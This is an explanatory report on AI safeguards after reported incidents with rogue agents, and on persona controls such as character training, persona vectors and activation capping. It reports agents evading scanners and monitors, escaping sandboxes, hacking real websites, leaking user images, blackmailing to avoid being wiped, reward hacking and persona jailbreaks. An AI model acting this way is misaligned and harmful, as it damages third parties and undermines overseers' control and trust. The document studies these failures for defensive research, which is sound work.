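None of this shows that the same safeguards would hold for a stronger model. A system prompt, whether or not it counts as a persona control, works only if the model follows it. ExploitGym's instructions limited the agents to the intended flaw, and they spent days trying to get around that rule. It is also unclear whether the hundredfold figure describes the model that led the attack. OpenAI created the new test after the incident and stopped all use of that model on 25 July, so it may have tested other models. A more persistent model could start with a higher rate of attempts and respond less to the prompt.

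Action review can fail in a different way, because the reviewer must understand an action to recognise the danger. A stronger agent could divide an attack into steps that each look harmless, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it split a credential in two to get it past a scanner. OpenAI also ran the reviewer on recorded actions by agents that had no reviewer to evade. Those agents would probably have acted differently if they had faced one, since METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks.

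The agreement between METR, Redwood and OpenAI left the effectiveness of safeguards out of the investigation. The comparison therefore relies on OpenAI's own tests, and the company calls its results for the Codex prompt and action review preliminary.

### What came out in September

OpenAI's agents had also been active on other people's websites. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that the agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) quotes the company's admission that it had not disclosed the episode. Researchers then identified at least 12 more websites that the agents had reached (Nolan, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers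 say*, 2026).

eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* gives OpenAI's reason for treating the cases differently. The company had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, because it affected the security of other organisations, and disclosed it within a day of discovering its role. It had classed the wiki episode as misalignment, similar to behaviour it had already described in public. That left the wiki's owners and users to learn from outside researchers whose agents had been writing on the site.

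On 25 September OpenAI disclosed 53 instances of agents posting ChatGPT users' images online. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported that the agents had sent the images from internal training and testing systems to image-hosting sites, at unlisted links. The users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026), it was unclear whether the 53 were images or users. OpenAI said that the images had been filtered to dissociate them from their owners, but it declined to say whether they showed real people. Hosting companies had removed most of the images by then.

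These users had used only public chat, but an internal system exposed their images. Controls on what ChatGPT writes in a conversation could not have prevented this. Business customers faced less risk of this kind of exposure because OpenAI does not train on their data unless an administrator opts in.

In the same week, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards and alignment. This pause was separate from the two-week pause in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company expected its review of agents' past behaviour to take months.

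*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked real systems during testing. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including sandbox escapes, hijacked websites and attempts to avoid monitors. Some attempts failed, some incidents came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

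Even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce thousands of events, because developers make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of adversarial tests. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts.

But the 1.5% is the rate for tasks that the model could not solve without escaping, so applying it to all runs overestimates the number of attempts. Suppose a company makes 500,000 runs, 50,000 of them on such tasks. Those 50,000 would produce 750 escape attempts. If the model also tried to escape in 0.1% of the other 450,000 runs, the total would be 1,200, compared with 7,500 if the 1.5% applied to every run. The investigations cover several kinds of misbehaviour at more than one company, as well as incidents outside testing, so the overall count can still reach tens of thousands.

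The total also depends on what counts as one incident. In mid-September, a person briefed on OpenAI's review said the company had found roughly two dozen incidents, less than a hundredth of the number Mills reported soon afterwards. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident, as about 700 misbehaving agents, or as more than 17,000 recorded events. A count of incidents means little unless the company also explains how it counted them and how serious they were.

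## How persona controls work and what they achieve

Most of the safeguards that OpenAI examined after the Hugging Face incident check the model's actions from outside. Persona controls instead act on the character the model enacts. A model that reliably behaves like a careful, honest assistant should attempt fewer harmful actions in any setting. In the formula for expected incidents, persona controls can lower p, the rate of out-of-bounds attempts, but they do not change the model's authority.

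### Where the character comes from

During pre-training, a model learns to predict text. To predict novels, interviews and forum posts well, it has to predict what different kinds of people would say next, so it learns to imitate many characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that post-training selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, a chatbot user is mostly interacting with that character, much as a reader of a novel encounters its hero rather than its author. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, say the idea is not original to them.

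According to the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would answer that way, and training makes the Assistant more like that character. This would explain a result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. A programmer who secretly puts security holes in other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training may have pushed the Assistant towards a malicious character. A helpful character would also write insecure code if asked, and when the training prompts openly asked for it, the wider misbehaviour did not appear, even though the model was learning to write the same code.

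Some evidence from inside the network also supports this. Researchers found a pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The same pattern appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters.

Some behaviour fits the theory less well. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a mistake few people with their mathematical ability would make, and meaningless strings of text can make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model is still enacting the Assistant, but badly. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove. They leave open whether the persona explains all of a model's behaviour.

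If the theory is even roughly right, developers can change what a model does by changing its character. They can do this in several ways, each requiring different access to the model.

| Control | What it acts on | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Character training | The weights | The developer, or anyone able to retrain an open-weight model |
| System prompt | The text the model reads first | The developer and, usually, the business customer |
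| Persona vectors | Internal activity, during training or use | Whoever trains or runs the weights |
| Activation capping | Internal activity, during use | Whoever runs the weights |

### Training a character from written principles

Character training starts with a written description of the character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. Developers publish little about the exact procedure. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents an open version that others can inspect and repeat.

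Researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a malicious one. A "teacher" model answered a set of prompts while following the statements, and the model in training answered the same prompts without them. The model was then trained to answer more like the teacher and less as it had on its own. Finally, it wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on all of them. This filled in details that the statements left out.

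Maiya and colleagues then tried to make the models break character by telling them to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They used a classifier to identify which of the 11 characters each reply matched. Characters created by a system prompt often disappeared, and the models replied as the ordinary assistant. Trained characters persisted best on average.

In a harder test, the untrained model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. The classifier's score for recognising the right character, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.95 for two models and 0.86 for the third. Without the last training step, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.84.

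In most cases, the training had little effect on general ability. One exception was a character that put the flourishing of humanity first, which lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 54.7% to 47.9%. All three models had fewer than 10 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have. The same steps produced the malicious character, so someone who stole a model's weights could use those steps to replace a good character with a bad one.

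*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude models acting as agents in invented scenarios had blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers traced this largely to a gap in Claude 4's training. Nearly all of Anthropic's examples of harmless behaviour were chats without tools, and the character the model learned from them did not carry over reliably when it acted as an agent. Sabotage was also more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

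They tried several additions to the training of Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it still misbehaved in three such scenarios.

| Added training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | About 1% |
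| A much smaller set of chats advising users on ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Showing the right action helped much less than showing the reasons for it. The advice chats, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, are the most encouraging result. They resemble the test far less than the other examples do, so the improvement is less likely to be specific to the test. The model trained on them also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the chats mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate rose to 19%.

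Another approach was to train on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The persona selection model predicts that a language model learns how AIs behave partly from science fiction, where many of them are villains, and this training addresses that problem. In the best experiment of this kind, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

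Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it. OpenAI's agents had trained on such tasks before they broke into Hugging Face.

### Setting a character with a system prompt

A system prompt takes much less work, because the writer only has to describe the character in ordinary language. The model predicts its reply from all the preceding text, so a description at the start makes replies in that character more likely.

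The prompt's effect can fade as the conversation grows. A 200-word prompt makes up half of the text after 200 words of conversation but only 2% after 9,800. A model does not weight text simply by length, but researchers suspect that the prompt receives less of the model's attention as other text accumulates. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an experiment that found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation.

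*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports tests of three models instructed to be sarcastic or cold. Both characters weakened over long conversations in all three models, and the cold character became more empathetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept up the sarcasm best. This fading can be harmless or even welcome if the prompt describes an unpleasant character, but it is a problem for a business that relies on its prompt to keep an agent cautious.

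The wording of a system prompt also matters. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), researchers altered models' internal activity to make them harmful companions in conversation. A protective system prompt developed from the models' harmful replies countered this behaviour significantly better than generic prompts did. The altered models still did as well as the originals on a standard safety test of 520 prompts, so a developer who relied on that test alone would have missed the change.

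### Persona vectors

As a model processes each word or part of a word, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The list marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some character traits correspond to directions in that space. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find these directions. Given a trait such as flattery, the method generates prompts that bring it out and prompts that bring out the opposite, then subtracts the average activations for the second set from those for the first. If the average were (4, 1) with flattery and (1, 1) without it, the persona vector would be (3, 0).

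Adding the vector to the model's activations while it writes, which researchers call steering, makes the model flatter more, and subtracting it makes the model flatter less. This shows that the vector affects the behaviour and does not just accompany it.

Developers can also use persona vectors to monitor a model. The "evil" vector becomes active before the model starts an evil reply, so a developer could in principle intervene before the user sees anything.

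Steering a model after training can remove a bad trait, but it makes the model less capable. Anthropic got better results by adding the vector for the unwanted trait during training. Because the vector supplies the trait, the model can fit bad training data without acquiring the trait itself, and the developer then removes the vector after training. Models trained this way kept their good behaviour with little or no loss on a test of general knowledge.

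The vectors can also identify bad data before a model is trained on it. In a large set of real conversations, they flagged examples that another AI model had missed, such as requests for romantic role-play, which tended to make a model more sycophantic. This could help a developer that uses one model to prepare data for the next, though the experiments covered only two small open-weight models.

Steering can also make a model's replies less coherent. Maiya and colleagues had an AI judge compare steered replies with those of their character-trained models, and it picked the trained models' replies as more coherent 78–94% of the time, depending on the model.

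### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector tracks one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that tracks how far a model is from its default character as a whole. They studied the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They chose 275 roles, from consultant and debugger to ghost and leviathan. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. An AI judge picked out the answers that really were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over them. They did the same for answers the model gave as its ordinary self. The axis is the difference:

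Assistant Axis = mean default activation − mean role activation

Lu and colleagues found a similar direction by applying principal component analysis to the roles alone. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from roles such as reviewer and consultant to fantastical or theatrical ones such as bard and ghost. The default Assistant was very close to the reviewer and consultant end. In each model's middle layer, the similarity between this direction and the axis was above 0.71, where 1 means identical.

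The axis also seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers steered pre-trained models towards the Assistant end, the models increasingly described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. This fits the claim that post-training selects from characters the model has already learned.

Steering models away from the Assistant made them stop identifying as AIs. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally answered that it was a language model called Qwen, but after steering it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

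A persona-based jailbreak exploits this flexibility by telling the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 pairings of such instructions with harmful questions, across 44 categories of harm. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given only the question. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the harmful answers. The steered model usually still discussed the subject but suggested something harmless, such as organising a boycott instead of sabotaging a business.

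### Drift in ordinary conversations

A model can also leave its default character without anyone trying to make it do so. To study this, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long, and measured each reply's position on the axis.

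Coding and writing conversations kept the models within the Assistant's normal range. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved all three models well away from it, regardless of which AI played the user. Messages that revealed emotional distress or pressed the model to describe its inner experience were especially likely to do this. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model within that normal range.

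The user's latest message had the most influence on where the model's next reply fell on the axis, so drift need not build up slowly. The message's content explained 53–77% of the variation in that position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Changing the subject can therefore bring the model back to the Assistant character. In one conversation, a jailbreak had Qwen playing a broker of inside information, and it answered a series of unethical questions. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, Qwen returned to the Assistant's range and, in half of the repeated trials, refused to help with a fake passport.

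Models further from the Assistant are more likely, but not certain, to give harmful answers. The researchers used 2,750 opening exchanges to put the models into different roles, then followed each with harmful questions. A model's position after the opening correlated with the rate of harmful answers at r = 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15–27% of the variation in that rate. Models close to the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. The role also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

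Longer simulated conversations showed how this could affect a vulnerable user. Qwen told a user with growing delusions, whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality." Llama came to present itself as a user's special companion, then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. By then, both models had moved far from the Assistant persona. Because the users were simulated, these conversations show how such a failure can develop but not how often it happens to real people.

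### How activation capping works

Constant steering towards the Assistant would reduce these failures but could make the model less capable. Activation capping steps in only when the model's activity falls below a set level on the axis. At each chosen layer, it applies this rule:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at that layer, and v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, a number that measures how far the activations point towards the Assistant. The floor τ (tau) is the lowest projection the rule allows, and min takes the smaller of two numbers. The arrow means the result on the right replaces h.

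Suppose the floor is 5 and the projection is 2. Then 2 − 5 = −3, which is smaller than 0, so the rule subtracts −3v. This is the same as adding 3v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 6, then 6 − 5 = 1. The smaller of 1 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes.

The rule moves the activations only along the axis. If v is (1, 0) and h is (2, 7), the result is (5, 7), and the second number, which might represent the subject of the conversation, stays the same. The length of v also matters, because if it were 2, adding 3v would raise the projection by 12 instead of 3 and overshoot the floor.

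Lu and colleagues tried different floors and groups of layers on Qwen and Llama. They got the best results with a floor at the 25th percentile of the projections they had recorded while mapping the roles, applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that capping leaves most behaviour untouched. But Lu and colleagues also report that this floor is close to the average projection for ordinary Assistant replies, so capping probably makes small changes to many of them as well.

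Those changes seem to do little damage. Capping cut harmful answers to the persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% (roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary) without reducing performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversations about delusions and isolation with capping on, the models responded more cautiously and encouraged the users to connect with other people.

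A 60% cut from the original success rates of 65.3–88.5% would still leave 26–35% of attacks successful, far above the rate for the same questions without a jailbreak. The researchers also chose the layers and the floor based on results from these same tests, so the cut might be smaller on new ones. The jailbreaks came from an existing collection, so nobody had designed them to get past capping.

Lu and colleagues did not test agents that use tools, frontier models, or models trained to reason at length before answering. In their coding conversations, the models only discussed code. The experiments therefore do not show whether capping would stop an agent from deleting a database or searching for a way out of a sandbox.

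### Research since January 2026

*The Assistant Axis* was a spotlight paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and other researchers have begun to build on it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) constructs a similar direction from the difference between Assistant and role-play activations. Steering certain internal features moved a model along this direction, which supports the basic finding. However, the researchers treat the direction only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction for the Assistant's character.

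*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether coding keeps a model in character. The researchers collected 57 long sessions with coding agents, most of them in software engineering. At various points, they copied the session and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. They compared the answer with one given after meaningless text of the same length. An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant.

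On one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the filler. For example, a model that normally said it had no preferences might name Python as its favourite. The change usually appeared early and did not keep growing. In a September extension, the gap was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and almost zero for GPT-6.

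This qualifies the finding that coding is safe, but it does not show that long coding sessions make models dangerous. The questions measured tone and stated preferences, and answers to plain factual questions hardly changed. The size of the effect also depends on the judge. Across the full set of sessions, five AI judges disagreed even about whether the average score had gone up or down, though a change in style also appeared in measures that used no judge. All 23 models were continuing a session that Claude had produced, so for most of them the test partly measured whether they picked up another model's manner.

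A short reminder placed in the conversation restored the usual tone in nearly every model tested. The reminder worked better in the conversation than in the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.00 with the reminder in the conversation and 2.57 with it in the system prompt, and the other three Claude models showed smaller differences in the same direction. This fits the idea that recent text influences a model more than instructions given much earlier.

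Ding and colleagues also tried steering Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis after a coding session. The projection recovered as they steered harder, but the judge's rating of the answers fell slightly. They added a fixed push at one layer and measured tone rather than harm, so this was not a direct test of capping. Still, a monitor that tracks only the projection could show that the character had recovered when the replies had not.

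No developer appears to have announced that it uses activation capping in a product, and Lu and colleagues describe production use as an open challenge. The nearest known case is Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard against helping to develop AI models, which Willison criticised. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had listed steering vectors among the methods it might use for this safeguard, but dropped the plan within 48 hours. The safeguard was meant to limit an ability rather than to keep the model in character.

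## Limits of persona controls in each setting

A persona control can prevent a harm only if a better character would have prevented it. Many failures in public chat meet this condition, but fewer do in business use, where agents often do damage while trying to help. Inside the developing company, staff can change or remove the character.

### Public chat

When a chatbot turns into a devoted companion and endorses a user's delusion, the failure comes from the character it is enacting. Keeping it close to its default character therefore addresses the cause. In tests on open models, capping did this and cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%.

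Some services, such as Character.AI, could not use capping in this form. People go there for role-play, and capping would pull every vampire or pirate back towards a consultant. Distance from the Assistant is also a poor guide to which characters to stop, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from it. A role-play service would instead have to watch for specific traits, such as malice or flattery.

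Capping does little when the model gives dangerous help without drifting from its usual persona. That persona is helpful, so a user who hides a harmful purpose may still get help. For example, someone posing as a toxicology lecturer could get a courteous, well-organised answer without causing any drift.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) shows that disguising a harmful request can work without role-play. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to a set of harmful requests in their original wording, but it gave harmful answers to 8% of them when they were rewritten as maths problems. Training the model on written rules, including one against causing harm, reduced these answers. But even a model with a good character cannot check whether a user is telling the truth, so public products still need classifiers that judge the content whatever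 the tone.

### Whether good character carries over to agents

A 2025 Anthropic study of simulated blackmail made this question prominent. In one version, an AI agent handles a company's e-mail and has the goal of serving American interests. The agent learns from the messages that the company is about to wipe it, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle, the employee in charge, is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes used blackmail to save themselves. In a separate test of Claude Opus 4 alone, it did so in 84% of runs, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

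Those models are now old, and Anthropic has since changed its training. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail: safety training might have encouraged it by accident, other training might have carried over into this behaviour, or safety training might have left a gap. They favour the last explanation, partly because further reinforcement learning improved the models' behaviour. On this account, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

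Training that included the reasons for good behaviour cut misconduct in such scenarios from 22% to about 1%. When facing the wipe, a model trained on chats about ethical dilemmas listed its options, rejected blackmail because it would violate Kyle's privacy, and accepted the company's decision.

A low blackmail rate can also come from training on scenarios like the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail and sabotage tests, though a zero score does not rule out rare misbehavior. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without misbehaving.

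Part of the original gap may have arisen because the earlier model had learned to behave well only in text that looked like a chat. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety chats. The model never needed the tools, but training on these chats improved its behaviour as an agent slightly faster than training on the plain ones did.

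OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second model on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither set. The good examples helped on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but the three models' average scores did not differ significantly on agent tests, which included coding tasks that were impossible without cheating.

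The two companies' experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Anthropic used documents describing Claude's constitution and fictional AIs, and in some experiments it added safety training afterward. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also combined documents with later alignment training and substantially reduced misconduct by agents, so documents alone may not be enough.

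Reinforcement learning can teach good character too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models' behavior also improved on subjects not used in training, and the improvement lasted under adversarial pressure.

Most business customers cannot retrain the model, but they can write its system prompt. In one experiment in *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026), giving GPT-4.1 the role of a principal cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 11% when the secret was an affair. When the secret was a bribe, a combined role of principal and mother worked best, cutting the rate from 36% to 8%. These are large effects for a few words, but they did not eliminate blackmail. A business would also have to guess which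 role suits a situation it has not foreseen.

General tests may miss misbehaviour that appears only in one line of work. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The training data was artificial, but a fishing company using such a model would encounter a persona that the standard tests had not measured.

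Agents can also affect each other's character. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), a default agent played social dilemma games with a benevolent agent and a malicious one. Afterwards the default agent scored higher on Machiavellianism and on willingness to use social engineering. A business whose agents negotiate with other companies' agents cannot choose those agents' character.

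### Excess permissions and mistaken beliefs

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to fix a credential problem. A more cautious character might have led it to ask first, but could not have narrowed the key's permissions, and an agent convinced that it was deleting test data would have seen little reason to ask. If an agent made 20 damaging errors in a year, 15 because it misunderstood the situation and five because it knowingly broke a rule, a perfect persona control would prevent only the five rule violations.

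Prompt injection exploits the same weakness. An agent that mistakes an attacker's text for its employer's instructions can do harm by being helpful and obedient.

A well-behaved model might reasonably attack a target it believes is simulated, but it can be hard to tell whether a model really held that belief or is using it as an excuse. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had attacked real systems, as Fortune (2026) reported. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration by Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, gave it access.

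In one of these cases, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. A security company's scanner installed the package, which stole the company's credentials. According to The Decoder, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the 2026 date as evidence. The only model that stopped itself was an internal research model in another case.

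Anthropic later tested whether the false belief explained Mythos 5's behaviour. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked, so correcting the belief was not enough to prevent the attack.

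Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses on its public models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company said those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. If so, they would have worked whether the model was mistaken or making excuses.

### What escapes persona controls inside the company

Developers sometimes deliberately remove part of a model's character. A helpful-only model answers dangerous questions by design, so protection has to come from limits on who can use it and what it can access. It can still have a character in other respects. Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier work in which simply training away refusals made a model's character incoherent and its behaviour more broadly misaligned, and character training reduced these problems.

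Staff also test and use checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. A checkpoint may not yet have the character the company intends to release. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes how an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system during a hacking test in January 2026. Unfinished character training may not have been the cause, since later models did similar things.

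An employee who can edit the system prompt can give the model a different persona, and one who can retrain the model can make the change last. Someone who steals the weights can do both. Capping offers no protection once the weights are stolen, because it is a calculation that the developer's software performs while the model runs, and the thief can run the model without it.

### When training rewards bad behaviour

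Reinforcement learning can work against character training. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model without the character training. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. When the researchers kept rewarding rule-following on other prompts, the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%.

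The character-trained models retained their rules, but in 92% of their harmful answers they first argued that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The other model did so in 34% of its harmful answers. Reminding the models of their constitution did not restore the refusals, so a better system prompt would probably not fix this kind of damage.

Rewarding cheating on coding tasks had a similar effect. The character-trained models learned to cheat on code, but they still cheated about half as often as the other model on short writing tasks. AI monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheats on one coding benchmark. The model was small, and every coding task in training allowed cheating, so real training should weaken character more slowly.

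Learning to cheat can also lead a model into other misconduct. In late 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's production training. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious actors, sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, varied safety training, and inoculation prompting.

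Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is allowed. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. The models learned to cheat almost every time. Those trained without the permission became more misaligned in general, while those trained with it scored much like models that had never learned to cheat.

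This result supports persona-based methods. The model cheats and earns its reward in both cases, but, as with the insecure code, the behaviour implies different things about its character. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. If training only strengthened particular actions, a sentence permitting the cheating should make little difference to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

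Cheating leads to wider misconduct less reliably in other models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) got open models to cheat consistently, but the wider misconduct was uneven. One small model framed a colleague in 65% of runs of one test and misbehaved in less than 6% of runs on three others. Jose and Stastny add that this team found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

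Inoculation also leaves the cheating in place, and it can hide some of the wider misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. Without a system prompt, the model seemed much better aligned than one trained without inoculation. But harmless prompts, such as one asking it to be "maximally truth-seeking", brought out misaligned answers. A business could write such a prompt without knowing its effect. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the model trained on its own answers, as it would in reinforcement learning.

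Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model by training it on about 56,000 documents presenting cheating as acceptable. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents. A model's account of its own values is therefore a poor predictor of how later training will affect it.

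### Whether the model has goals beyond its persona

These methods would matter less if the character were only a disguise. On the "masked shoggoth" view, the language model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. If this is right, persona controls could pass every test and then fail when the model stopped playing the Assistant. On the "operating system" view, the model runs the character much as a computer runs a program, and any goals belong to the character. In that case, a developer that gets the character right has aligned the whole system.

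Marks and colleagues also describe a "router" that switches between characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies about what it knows, or it could switch to one whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the system deceives the user although none of its characters is lying. A chatbot trained to hold people's attention could similarly switch characters until it found one that did, and checking each character separately would miss this.

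In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a user's message instead of answering it. The message says that the task will be a dice problem if a coin lands heads and a plan to poison a city's water if it lands tails. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the message, the model before post-training mostly gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences therefore affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. This may be because the model itself has these preferences, as the "shoggoth" view holds, or because the Assistant character's traits also influence text outside its own turns.

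Other evidence counts against a strong shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as part of a data file. An agent with steady goals of its own would presumably show them in such text, but post-trained models mostly don't. This could change, because reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without human characters to copy, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go through self-play. But Marks and colleagues found their theory no less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

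*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona theory for the sake of argument but still concludes that the character of a model trained far beyond human ability would end up with values that people would not endorse. No real superintelligence appears in the text that models learn from, so such a model would have to extrapolate how its character would think. Training on maths and programming is also very unlike the way people develop their values.

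One commenter replies that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either. Another expects the character's traits to persist as abilities grow, and worries more about a character that only pretended to care from the start. A third proposes first aligning human-level AIs that do safety research, which would require less extrapolation. The experiments by Khursheed and colleagues give the second reply some support, since parts of the trained character survived, though the parts that training rewarded the model for breaking did not.

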